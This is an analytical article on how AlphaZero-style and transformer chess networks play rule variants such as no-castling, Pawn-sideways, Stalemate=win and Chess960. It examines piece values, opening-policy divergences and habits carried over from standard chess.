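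In Pawn-sideways chess, sideways steps make up 11.4% of all moves at 1 second per move and appear in 99.6% of games. In the main line after 1. e4, Black plays an early a5, which seems to leave a serious weakness on b5 that no black pawn can cover again. Nine moves later, the a5 pawn steps sideways to b5. Kramnik concludes that permanent pawn weaknesses don't exist in this variant.

The evidence shows more clearly which standard ideas fail than what replaces them. Even after studying AlphaZero's games, Kramnik calls the principles of play "somewhat mysterious" and says it isn't clear what each side should aim for. He does give an example of a standard idea failing. A rook can normally stop a lone passed pawn by controlling the square where it promotes, and White would lose his example ending in standard chess. In this variant, White's pawn steps sideways from b7 to c7, the rook follows it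 to the c-file, the pawn steps to d7, and Black can no longer stop it from promoting.

Some openings also become much weaker. The Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6) is slightly inferior but playable in standard chess, and it may be losing in Pawn-sideways chess. White won every game in a small sample at 1 minute per move, through a long-term advantage that is not obvious to a human player. The researchers call this result preliminary.

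### When stalemate wins

Making stalemate a win leaves the early game almost unchanged. The main line after 1. e4 is again the Berlin Defence, and its first eight moves are the same as the self-capture agent's. This agreement is not very strong evidence, because an agent's choice between the Berlin and 3... a6 can depend on the random start of training. If each run was equally likely to settle on either reply, two new agents would both match the standard one a quarter of the time by chance. Still, the agreement fits Kramnik's view that the openings and middlegames stay very similar.

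Counting stalemate as a win changes the endgame. If White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is Black's turn, Black is stalemated and White wins. In standard chess this is one of the first draws that beginners learn, and it is why a defender who is a pawn behind often welcomes exchanges. Two knights and a king can also force stalemate against a lone king in positions where they could not force mate.

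Kramnik was surprised not to find many more decisive games. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports 2.4% fewer draws than in standard chess at 1 second per move and 0.8% fewer at 1 minute. Kramnik thinks a defender can usually avoid the newly lost endings by choosing a different defence earlier. The agent learned to do this in training. A standard network might enter those endings because its value output would still rate them as draws. The small difference between two retrained agents therefore doesn't show that the old evaluations would be harmless.

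### What the pieces are worth

Standard players often count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. To see how the rules affect these values, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a very simple evaluation to the fast games:

g(s) = tanh(w·d)

For a position s, the vector d holds a constant 1 and the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights w say how much each difference counts. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1, the same scale as the result z. The researchers chose the weights that made (z − g(s))² as small as possible on average, then divided them all by the pawn's weight. These are the results, in pawns:

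| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling for ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
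| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Giving up a knight for two pawns is a net loss of about one pawn in standard chess, where a knight is worth 3.05 pawns. The loss shrinks to a quarter of a pawn in Torpedo chess, and in Pawn-sideways chess, where a knight is worth 1.80 pawns, the trade is slightly favourable. Giving up a rook for a bishop and a pawn loses 1.30 pawns in standard chess but is almost exactly even in Pawn-sideways, at 2.99 against 2.98.

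AlphaZero's play matches this arithmetic. Kramnik observes that in Pawn-sideways chess, AlphaZero often chooses to play with two pawns against a piece, or with a minor piece (a knight or bishop) and a pawn against a rook. A network trained on standard rules that valued a knight at three pawns would avoid trades it should accept in this variant.

The researchers fixed the pawn's value at 1, so a stronger pawn lowers the measured value of every other piece, and the knight hasn't necessarily become weaker. Its value relative to the queen is roughly the same, at 32% in standard chess and 30% in Pawn-sideways. The pawn has gone from a third of a knight to more than half.

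Small differences in the table don't mean much. In the six variants where pawns are no more mobile than usual, including standard chess, the knight's value ranges from 2.95 to 3.14 and the rook's from 4.76 to 5.63, so the self-capture knight's 3.10 is not meaningfully different from the standard 3.05. The values for Torpedo and Pawn-sideways are well outside those ranges, and the rule changes are by far the most likely explanation, even with only one training run per variant.

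The fit also ignores where the pieces stand, and it uses only positions from AlphaZero's own games. McGrath and colleagues fitted similar weights to the value output of a standard network and found that using squared error tends to underestimate the weights of pieces. Dividing by the pawn's weight may cancel part of this error, but not necessarily all of it. Still, the method gives values close to the familiar ones for standard chess, which is a reasonable check. Tomašev and colleagues offer the values for the variants only as a rough guide for new players.

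### Moves without a purpose

Some of the retrained agents' choices make no sense even under their own rules. At 1 second per move, about 1% of self-captures took a queen, and Tomašev and colleagues describe these as mostly unnecessary captures in positions that AlphaZero was already winning. At 1 minute per move, the rounded shares for the other pieces already add up to 100%, but there were only a tenth as many games, so one would expect only a handful of queen self-captures anyway.

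Similarly, the Stalemate=win agent often stalemated its opponent in positions where it could also have given mate, such as endings with king and queen against king. It won 37.2% of its decisive fast games by stalemate, and 31% of those at 1 minute per move, but not all of these wins depended on the new rule.

One of the sample games shows how little the agent favors quick wins. By move 56 White is clearly winning and has a strong rook check available, but plays a slower move. White later promotes a pawn, trades queens, and lets Black's king take the last white pawn on move 92. That leaves a king and rook against a lone king, where White can always force mate within sixteen moves. White takes twenty, mating on move 112.

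AlphaZero's training target, the result z, is +1 for any win, whether it takes two moves or sixty. Training used no discounting, which would have made later wins worth less. When several moves all lead to a certain win, their values are nearly equal, so the search mostly visits the moves that the policy already favours. Training then pulls the policy towards those moves, and a preference that arose by chance can persist because nothing corrects it. Tomašev and colleagues don't test this last step, but it would explain why the agent often chooses stalemate when mate is just as good.

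Resignation during training may add to the problem. In McGrath and colleagues' runs, 80% of the self-play games could end early when one side's expected score fell to 5% or less. If the variant agents trained the same way, they had less practice at finishing won games.

This seriously complicates the search for carried-over habits. When a network trained on standard chess plays a variant and makes a move that has no purpose under the new rules, it may be following an old habit, or it may be winning so easily that it rates many moves about equally. These retrained agents make pointless moves too, even though they never played standard chess. A better test would use positions where the move would weaken the network's position, or check whether a retrained network makes the move as often.

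Designers of later systems have tried to make their programs win sooner. One method is discounting, which values a win n plies away at γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a win in ten plies is worth 0.90 and a win in a hundred is worth 0.37. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes a different method in Leela Chess Zero, an extra output that predicts how many plies remain in the game. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on a single eight-GPU machine, using discounting in both the search and the training targets to favour converting won positions earlier. Whether the discounting helped is unresolved.

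## AlphaZero's standard opening preferences measured against each variant

A researcher has to compare a standard network with a retrained one in the same positions to tell which moves are carried-over habits and which are justified by the new rules. Tomašev and colleagues did this for the opening, and no other published study appears to have done so.

"Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero" uses two measures to compare opening preferences in standard chess with those in each variant. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one policy predicts openings drawn from another. The second estimates how many extra moves a player with standard preferences would have to consider in the variant. Both use only the policy, without search.

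### Predicting another agent's openings

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy q from a policy p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

Here s is a sequence of opening moves, and p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two policies would produce it. The sum runs over all possible sequences, too many to list, so the researchers drew 10,000 sequences from p and averaged log p(s) − log q(s). The result is zero if the policies are identical and grows as moves that are likely under p become less likely under q. Like entropy, it is measured in nats.

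Suppose a position has three legal moves, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under p and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under q. The first move contributes 0.6 × log 6, or about 1.08, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.1 × log(1/6), or about −0.18. These sum to a divergence of about 0.90 nats. Raising e to this power gives about 2.4, so a move drawn from p is typically about 2.4 times less likely under q.

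Swapping p and q usually changes the divergence and can make it infinite. For example, the self-capture agent's policy gives some probability to self-captures, which are illegal in standard chess and so have zero probability under the standard policy. If p is the self-capture policy and q is the standard one, q(s) is zero for every sequence containing a self-capture, and the divergence is infinite however rare those sequences are. For variants that add moves, Tomašev and colleagues therefore drew openings from the standard policy and used the variant's policy to predict them. For variants that remove moves, they did the reverse. Stalemate=win has the same legal moves as standard chess, so they could calculate the divergence both ways.

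| Variant | Openings drawn from | Predicted by | Divergence (nats) | Factor per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalemate=win | Variant | Standard | 2.50 | 1.13 |
| No castling for ten moves | Variant | Standard | 7.17 | 1.43 |
| No castling | Variant | Standard | 13.19 | 1.93 |
| Pawn one square | Variant | Standard | 20.28 | 2.76 |
| Stalemate=win | Standard | Variant | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Self-capture | Standard | Variant | 5.24 | 1.30 |
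| Semi-torpedo | Standard | Variant | 10.35 | 1.68 |
| Pawn-back | Standard | Variant | 11.70 | 1.79 |
| Torpedo | Standard | Variant | 11.89 | 1.81 |
| Pawn-sideways | Standard | Variant | 24.23 | 3.36 |

The last column spreads the divergence evenly over 20 plies. For no-castling chess, 13.19 / 20 is about 0.66, and e^0.66 is about 1.93, so each move is typically about half as likely under the standard policy as under the retrained one. Over the whole opening, this compounds to a factor of about 530,000. Tomašev and colleagues don't give the length of the sequences behind these divergences. Twenty plies is the natural assumption because their entropy figures use that length, but a different length would change the per-move factors.

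Only the first four rows show how well the standard policy predicts play in a variant. The self-capture row shows how well the self-capture agent predicts standard openings, none of which contains a self-capture. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the low figure of 5.24 to the rarity of the extra moves. Their explanation makes sense, but a standard network could fail to predict every good self-capture without raising this figure.

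The standard policy still predicts the no-castling agent's openings much better than guessing does. Their average negative log-probability under the standard policy is 40.84 nats, which is the divergence plus the no-castling agent's own entropy (27.65 nats). Guessing uniformly among the legal moves in standard chess would give 64.96 nats. The same sum for Pawn one square is 59.23 nats, not far from the figure for guessing, which should be somewhat lower in that variant because fewer moves are legal.

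### Probability stuck on illegal moves

These divergences probably overstate how poorly the standard network would play. Judging from the researchers' argument about legal moves, the standard policy could still assign probability to castling when they compared it with the no-castling policy. In a game, AlphaZero would set that probability to zero and rescale the rest.

Suppose the standard policy assigns castling a probability of 60%, and its other probabilities, once rescaled, match the no-castling policy exactly. The divergence is still log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats, because 60% of the standard policy's probability is on a move that is illegal in no-castling chess. If the king stays on its starting square and the path for castling is clear, this contribution to the divergence can recur on every turn.

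For the first 20 plies, the ten-move castling ban forbids exactly the same moves as the full ban. If the sequences were 20 plies long, a difference in legal moves can't explain why the standard policy predicts openings under the ten-move ban so much better, with a divergence of 7.17 nats compared with 13.19 under the full ban. A more likely explanation is that the agent under the ten-move ban develops much as a standard agent does because it can castle later, while the agent under the full ban has to find another arrangement for its king and rooks.

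Part of the divergence comes from the probability that the standard policy puts on castling, and the rest comes from disagreement over the other moves. Neither part can be negative, so the first is at most the total of 7.17 nats under the ten-move ban. It could be larger under the full ban, but the fully banned agent sometimes moves its king early, after which the standard policy can't put any probability on castling. So a good part of the 13.19 nats under the full ban probably comes from different preferences among legal moves.

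Pawn one square has the same problem with double pawn steps. The retrained agent gives a combined 60% of its policy to 1. d3, 1. e3, 1. c3 and 1. h3, while the standard agent gives these moves only 13%. But the standard agent also gives 38% to its favourite move, 1. d4, which is illegal in the variant. Excluding 1. d4 and rescaling would raise the 13% to about 21%, assuming that Tomašev and colleagues calculated the 13% with double steps still legal. Excluding 1. e4, 1. c4 and the other double steps would raise it further. The standard agent is poorly prepared for this variant, but less so than it appears from the raw figures.

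### How much could be chance?

Tomašev and colleagues do not report the divergence between two agents trained under the same rules, so there is no direct baseline for the effect of random initialization. McGrath and colleagues' four standard networks show that this effect can be large in a particular position, since they differ in their preferred reply for Black to the Ruy Lopez. The divergence in that position is at least 1.8 nats between the two networks that differ most. It adds less to an average over all openings because many never reach the Ruy Lopez.

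Stalemate=win is the closest substitute for a baseline. Its legal moves are the same as in standard chess and the rule change should barely affect the opening, so the 2.5 nats measured for it may be mostly chance. This pair of agents happened to agree on the Berlin Defence, and another pair might differ more. Still, 13.19 and 20.28 nats are so much higher that the rule changes are probably the main cause.

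### Extra moves to consider

A divergence doesn't tell a player how much there is to learn. Tomašev and colleagues therefore asked how many more candidate moves a player with the standard policy q should consider to match one with the variant's policy p. As before, e to the power of the entropy gives the number of candidate moves, written m_q for the standard policy. The researchers combine the two policies by taking the larger probability for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

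r_i = max(p_i, q_i) / Σ_j max(p_j, q_j)

The number of extra candidates is m_r − m_q, where m_r is the number of candidates under the combined policy. The researchers average this difference over positions reached by drawing moves from the variant's policy. The result stays finite even when q is zero, as it is for moves that are illegal in standard chess, so the measure can use the variant's own openings for all nine rule changes, including self-capture.

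In the earlier three-move example, the larger probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives a combined policy of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its entropy is about 1.055 nats, equivalent to 2.87 moves, while the entropy of q is about 0.898 nats, equivalent to 2.45 moves. The standard player therefore needs about 0.42 extra candidate moves.

The most probable move under q is the least probable under p, even though the adjustment sounds small. If p is right, a player without search that always chose q's most probable move would be wrong in every such position. A player with search would have less trouble, because q gives each of the three moves at least 10% and the search would soon examine them all.

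The measure can also be negative. Suppose q gives each of the three moves a probability of one third. The combined policy is then about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, equivalent to 2.88 moves, and subtracting q's three candidates gives −0.12. A policy identical to p would score 0. By this measure, a player who gives every move equal probability therefore appears better prepared than one whose policy matches p, because the first player was already considering every move.

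The most extreme published value, Torpedo's −1.8 at the first move, comes partly from the breadth of the standard agent's policy. The Torpedo agent gives 66% of its policy to 1. d4, while the standard agent gives it 38% and spreads the rest more widely. Tomašev and colleagues interpret the negative score as a sign that the standard agent's first candidates effectively already include Torpedo's. That's reasonable for this position, since both agents favour 1. d4, but the first-move score doesn't measure whether the standard agent would notice a pawn jumping from b4 to b6 later in the game.

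The measure can err in the other direction too. The number of extra candidates can exceed m_p, the number that the variant's own player considers, although Tomašev and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose both players give half their probability to the same move, and each spreads the other half evenly over eight moves that the other player ignores. Each has about 5.7 candidates, but the combined policy has 12, so the standard player apparently needs 6.3 extra candidates, more than the variant's player has in total. The published proof fails because it treats max(p, q) log max(p, q) as equal to the larger of p log p and q log q, which is often false for small probabilities. The error doesn't affect the calculated averages, but it invalidates their supposed upper limit.

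How the averages change during the opening is more useful than any single value. For Pawn one square, the number of extra candidates slowly falls as pawns leave their starting rank and pieces come out. This is expected if the variant differs from standard chess mainly in how pawns reach their squares. For self-capture, the number slowly rises, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that reasonable self-captures become more common towards the middlegame. The number for Stalemate=win also rises slowly from zero, presumably because some positions now lead to different endgame results.

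The published curves stop at ply 20, just as some of these differences begin to grow, so they don't cover the endgames in which Stalemate=win differs most from standard chess.

### Preferences and playing strength

Neither measure accounts for how good the moves are. A harmless difference in preference raises the divergence, while neglecting a single move can lose a game but add little to an average over thousands of openings.

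An average also doesn't show where the policies disagree. A divergence of 13.19 nats could mean that all 20 moves are about half as likely under the standard policy. It could also mean that 17 moves are equally likely under both policies and the other three are about 80 times less likely under the standard one. The second pattern would be much more harmful, because AlphaZero's search will usually still examine a move at half its proper probability but may never examine one at an eightieth. A breakdown by ply and move would show whether the disagreement is concentrated on the h-pawn advances and king moves that the no-castling agent uses to replace castling.

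### Castling rights that training never paired with the starting position

Anyone running a standard network in no-castling chess must decide what input to give it. Silver and colleagues describe an input of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid. Of these, 112 represent the latest eight positions, with 14 planes per position for the pieces and repetitions. The other seven give the player's colour, the number of moves played, the number of moves without progress and the four castling rights.

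At the start of a standard game, the network's input has a blank history, a move count of zero and all four castling signals on. Players can lose the right to castle only after the game begins, so self-play from the normal starting position never trains the network on a blank history with the signals off, which is the input for the first position of a no-castling game.

The operator could leave the signals on and forbid castling. The input would then be familiar to the network but would wrongly indicate that castling is available, so the network would probably prepare to castle as usual. The resulting mistakes would be a poor test of whether it can adapt, because nothing in the input would reflect the new rule.

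Switching the castling signals off describes the rule correctly but gives the network an unfamiliar input. In training, the signals were off in many later positions, often because the player had already castled, so the network may have learned to associate their being off with a safe king, which would be wrong here. But training also included positions where a king in the centre had lost the right to castle, and the network may be able to apply what it learned from those. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

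Tomašev and colleagues don't specify which input they used for the comparison. They wanted every move in p to be legal in q, which suggests that the standard network received ordinary standard-chess inputs, with the signals on. In that case, the 13.19 nats were measured using a network that still chooses moves as if it could castle. The figure with the signals off could be lower or higher.

Chess.com's engine championship avoided the problem by starting games with moves that are legal in standard chess. The blog post *CCC No-castling Events* (Chess for All Ages, 2021) describes the procedure. Each knight moves out, the rook beside it moves to the knight's square, and both pieces return. After eight moves by each side, every piece is back where it started, but neither side can castle. The castling signals are then correct, and the position is legal, though unusual. A network with AlphaZero's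 inputs would also receive a move count above zero and a history of rooks and knights returning to their starting squares.

### Matches without castling

Kai Laskos ran the most direct published test. He played two standard Leela networks against each other for 200 games under standard rules and 200 without castling, at 1 minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. In standard chess, the stronger network won 39 games, drew 157 and lost 4, a lead of 61 Elo points. Without castling, it won 43, drew 153 and lost 4, a lead of 69 points.

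The reported margins of error are about 21 and 22 points, so a difference of 7 or 8 points could easily be due to chance. White also scored about 55% in both matches. The networks therefore kept roughly the same relative strength, and nothing suggests that their play became much worse. But both had trained on standard chess, so the ban could have weakened each by 200 points against a retrained opponent without changing their scores against each other.

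A match between different kinds of engine can reveal more if the same engines also play with castling. *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* also describes a match between Stockfish 10, which used a handcrafted evaluation, and Fat Fritz, which used a network like AlphaZero's. Only White could castle, and Stockfish won by 60 points to 40. Without a standard match on the same hardware, the score doesn't show whether the rule hurt the network more or Stockfish was already stronger.

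In *AlphaZero to analyse "no-castling" match* (AdminX, 2021), another TalkChess thread, Madeleine Birchfield wrote that Stockfish's NNUE network was about 100 Elo points better than its handcrafted evaluation in standard chess, but that the two were about equal in Chess.com's no-castling games. The figure for standard chess is credible, since Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a lead of more than 80 points when the developers added the network in August 2020.

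Birchfield's explanation is also plausible. The network's inputs depend heavily on the king's square, and castling usually puts the king on the c-file or g-file. Without castling, the king often ends up on e1, f1, f2 or g2, where the network has had less training. If the claim is right, it is the best evidence that a standard network loses strength in no-castling chess. But it would show only a loss relative to the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish's developers tuned that on standard chess too, so it may also have become weaker.

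Birchfield gave no scores, however, and the supposed no-castling result may come largely from games in which at least one side could castle. The July 2021 post refers to results from "a few months ago", and the closest events in date are two matches that began in April. According to the blog Chess for All Ages, White kept the right to castle in these matches while Black lost some or all of it. In the first few games, Black could still castle on the queen's side, but the blog's author did not check whether this continued throughout.

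The file for an earlier event, from September 2020, is also irregular because its first game is an ordinary one in which Black castles on move four. In all four events, the operators, not the engines, chose White's first move. Anyone could check Birchfield's claim by counting the results in the game files, which are available.

No published match appears to pit a standard network against one retrained for no-castling chess, or to test a standard network in self-capture chess. The no-castling experiment should not be very difficult, since Birchfield thought that Stockfish's developers could easily train a no-castling network in a few days. A few thousand no-castling games between that network and the standard one, using the same search, would show how many Elo points the standard network loses by having trained on standard rules.

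## Search-free transformers in Chess960 and Horde

Two research teams have tested networks trained on standard chess on Chess960 without changing the weights. Both used transformers that choose moves without search, so any habit carried over from standard chess directly affects their moves.

### A small network drops 515 points

Ruoss and colleagues ran the first test in 2024, as a short addition to their study of standard chess. Their network has 9 million parameters. Given a position and a legal move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of the player's winning chances after that move. The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

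The network played mostly against other programs on the chess site Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2054 in standard blitz but only 1539 in Chess960. By the Elo formula, a player rated 515 points above an opponent should score about 95%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the shuffled positions differ too much from the training data for their models to handle.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Lichess rates Chess960 and standard chess in separate pools, and Ruoss and colleagues don't report how many Chess960 games the network played. But it faced mostly bots in both variants, and a difference between the pools probably doesn't account for more than 500 points.

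Memorised openings may not be the main reason the network plays worse in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data and went through it fewer than three times, so the network saw the standard starting position only a handful of times. They argue that its strong early play in standard chess is unlikely to come from memory. If they are right, the cause is more general, perhaps that what the network learned about where pieces belong applies less well in Chess960. Every game in its training data began with the bishops next to the king and queen and the rooks in the corners.

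Ruoss and colleagues tested only the smallest of their three main networks in Chess960. The other two, with 136 million and 270 million parameters, are stronger in standard chess, but nobody knows whether they would lose less strength in Chess960.

### Copying Stockfish's best moves

Mészáros and colleagues published a much more detailed study in October 2025. Their network has about 270 million parameters, like the largest one in the earlier study, and it learned from the same collection of positions. But it learned a different task. For each position, Stockfish 16 had spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, or about 1.5 seconds in total for a typical position, and the move with the highest evaluation became the label. Training minimised

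L = −log P(a | s)

Here s is the position, a is Stockfish's best move, and P(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to that move. The loss depends only on this probability, so the network gets no information about how good the other moves are.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed positions that can only arise when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 0.4% of the data. The network trained on the remaining 525 million positions, going through them almost five times. The removed types could then be used to test the network on positions unlike any in training. Chess960 starting positions hardly needed removing, because the king, queen and bishops can't leave a standard back rank until a pawn moves.

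The network reads a position as a line of text that lists the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and a few other details. The text doesn't name the variant, so the network can only infer from the position itself that the game has changed. It assigns probabilities to 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one, even if that move is illegal. AlphaZero and the players that Ruoss and colleagues built choose only among legal moves, so their games can't show whether their networks have learned the rules.

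### Legal moves in strange positions

Mészáros and colleagues first tested single moves. They checked whether each move was legal and whether it was among the best moves according to Stockfish 17:

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Standard puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
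| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Back rank shuffled without Chess960's restrictions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

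The network learned how the pieces move, not just which moves are common in familiar positions. In the unusual puzzles, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000 positions. All four moved a pinned piece, which would have exposed the network's own king to capture. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 positions, so it usually handled them correctly.

The last row shows that the network can play legal moves without playing well. White has up to 15 knights and four rooks, and the network still finds a legal move nine times out of ten. But such a position might have about 70 legal moves. If so, a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time, and the network does no better.

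Even this comparison is a little unfair to the network. A player with a dozen extra knights, or with extra queens, can win in many ways, so choosing a different move from Stockfish's may do no harm. The puzzles are a better test of strength because each has only one good move, except when several moves give mate. The network does almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on the standard ones, completely solving 54.7% and 58.8% of them respectively.

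In full games, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in standard chess and 99.36% were legal in Chess960, which is impressive for a network given no information about the change. But apart from castling, the pieces move the same way in both games, so the legality figure mainly reflects knowledge that should carry over and doesn't show whether the network's plans still make sense.

### Weaker play against Stockfish

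To measure strength, Mészáros and colleagues held a tournament in each game between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish. Every pair played 100 games, so each player had 500. These are the scores:

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 75% | 79% |
| Stockfish level 3 | 64% | 71% |
| Stockfish level 2 | 46% | 52% |
| Stockfish level 1 | 34% | 39% |
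| Stockfish level 0 | 19% | 23% |
| Transformer | 61% | 36% |

The network fell from third place to fifth, and its score fell by 25 percentage points. Luck would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about 3 points, so the fall is certainly real. The network's tournament rating went from about 105 Elo points above the average of the five Stockfish versions to about 130 below it, a loss of roughly 240 points if the weakened versions of Stockfish are about equally strong in both games.

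In the Chess960 games, Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides before the contestants took over, so the network's own opening moves can't explain this loss. The standard games started from known opening positions. After Stockfish's moves, some of the network's Chess960 pieces were presumably on squares they rarely reach in standard chess, but Mészáros and colleagues don't analyse which positions gave the network trouble.

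Illegal moves could explain part of the loss if each one forfeited the game. In Chess960, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal, so about 23% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal choice, compared with 3% in standard chess. The paper doesn't specify what happened after such a choice. In Horde, only 95.96% of moves were legal, so about four in five 40-move games would contain an illegal choice, yet the network still won 15% of its games. That would be unlikely if every illegal choice had lost the game immediately, so the tournament program probably replaced illegal moves with legal ones.

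### First moves from 959 starting positions

The most direct evidence of a carried-over habit comes from an appendix. Mészáros and colleagues gave the network all 959 Chess960 starting positions other than the standard one and recorded its first move as White. They did the same with Stockfish:

| First move | Transformer | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | 360 | 150 |
| c4 | 335 | 117 |
| e4 | 70 | 148 |
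| f4 | 44 | 124 |
| a4, b4, g4 or h4 | 20 | 309 |
| A pawn one square forward | 22 | 85 |
| A knight move | 74 | 26 |
| No legal move listed | 34 | 0 |

The published counts for the network add up to 925 out of 959, or 96.45%. Mészáros and colleagues report the same percentage of legal moves for these positions, so the missing 34 are almost certainly the network's illegal moves.

The network played d4 or c4 in 695 positions, and Stockfish did so in 267. The network advanced an a-, b-, g- or h-pawn two squares in only 20 positions, compared with 309 for Stockfish. Both d4 and c4 are normal first moves in standard chess, while g4 is usually a poor one. The network seems to have kept this ranking when the pieces behind the pawns changed.

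In standard chess, moving the b-pawn or g-pawn does little for the rook and knight on that side. But in 420 of the 960 Chess960 positions, at least one white bishop starts in a corner, and it can't move until the pawn diagonally in front of it does. Stockfish moved the b-pawn or g-pawn first in 208 positions, while the network did so in 10. Freeing a bishop is a natural explanation for many of Stockfish's pawn moves, but Mészáros and colleagues don't break the counts down by starting position, so this isn't certain.

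The network doesn't ignore the arrangement completely, however. Suppose that it chose its moves in the same proportions but without looking at the back rank. It would then agree with Stockfish only by chance, and the expected number of agreements would be

Σ nᵢ mᵢ / 959

where nᵢ and mᵢ are the numbers of times that the network and Stockfish played move i. The moves d4 and c4 contribute about 56 and 41, and the total is about 118. The actual agreement was 22.7%, or 218 positions. With these proportions, the largest possible number of agreements is 449. So the network has a strong default of d4 or c4, but it adapts its choice to the arrangement to some extent.

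Two missing figures limit what these counts can show. Mészáros and colleagues don't report the network's move in the standard starting position, so there is no direct evidence that it favours d4 and c4 there too. They also don't report how often Stockfish's labels in the training data recommended each pawn move in the opening. If d4 and c4 made up three-quarters of the labels in early positions with those pawns still on their starting squares, the network would be repeating the proportions it learned. If they made up much less, something other than those proportions must explain why the network favours them.

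It would also help to know what the 34 illegal moves were, because they could be evidence that the network carries over habits from standard chess. An attempt to play a knight from g1 to f3 with no knight on g1 would suggest this, but unrelated mistakes would not be evidence either way.

There is also no network retrained on Chess960 to compare it with. Stockfish is a reasonable stand-in for good Chess960 play, but it searches, so a search-free network trained on Chess960 might also differ from it. Such a network might well play d4 more often than Stockfish, since occupying the centre is useful from most starting positions. The excess of d4 and c4 is strong evidence of a habit learned from standard chess, but playing without search could account for part of the excess.

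### What the preference for d4 and c4 costs

A difference in first moves need not be a difference in strength. Stockfish has to pick one move even when several are almost equally good, and in the opening they often are. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used Stockfish to measure how hard it is to single out the best move. If the best move is better than the second-best by Δ, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the difficulty in bits is

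S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

Two equally good moves give 1 bit, and a large gap between their evaluations gives almost 0. Barthelemy followed Stockfish's preferred line from each of the 960 positions and found that White's first ten moves totalled 4.97 bits on average, or about half a bit per move. If every gap were the same size, each would be about 9 centipawns, less than a tenth of a pawn. A player who always chose the second-best move would therefore often lose very little.

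Stockfish's first choice is also unstable. Barthelemy found that the most extreme evaluations of starting positions changed a lot as the engine searched deeper. A shallow search gave White an advantage of nearly six pawns in one position, but no advantage reached even one pawn in a deep search. Mészáros and colleagues compared Stockfish 17's moves with Stockfish 16's labels for 100 standard test positions and found that the two versions agreed on only about 63% of them. The network's 22.7% agreement in Chess960 is low, but the realistic maximum is well below 100%.

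Many of the 695 d4 and c4 moves may therefore well be good. The network's first move was among Stockfish's top three in about half the positions and among the top ten in 89%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because White usually has about 20 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten about half the time. Measuring how much the habit weakens the network's play would require the difference between Stockfish's evaluations of the network's move and the best move in each position. Mészáros and colleagues don't report these differences.

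### Almost equal on Lichess?

The Lichess results seem to conflict with the tournament. On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 1550 in standard bullet, a very fast form of chess, and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it is almost as good at Chess960 as at standard chess against Lichess players. They suggest that human opponents, unlike Stockfish, also get weaker when they can't use memorised openings.

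This explanation is plausible, but the network faced very different opponents in the two games:

| | Standard bullet | Standard blitz | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1493 ± 61 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Games | 100 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 13% | 57% | 76% |
| Opponents' average rating | 1572 | 1544 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Score | 44.5% | 52.5% | 30% | 30% |
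| Rating implied by the score | 1534 | 1561 | 1894 | 1503 |

The last row gives the rating that the Elo formula implies from the score and the opponents' average rating. This is fairly close to the official rating for both kinds of standard chess, but 323 points higher than the official rating for Chess960 and 325 points higher for Horde. A player rated 1571 should score only about 6% against opponents rated 2041, not 30%.

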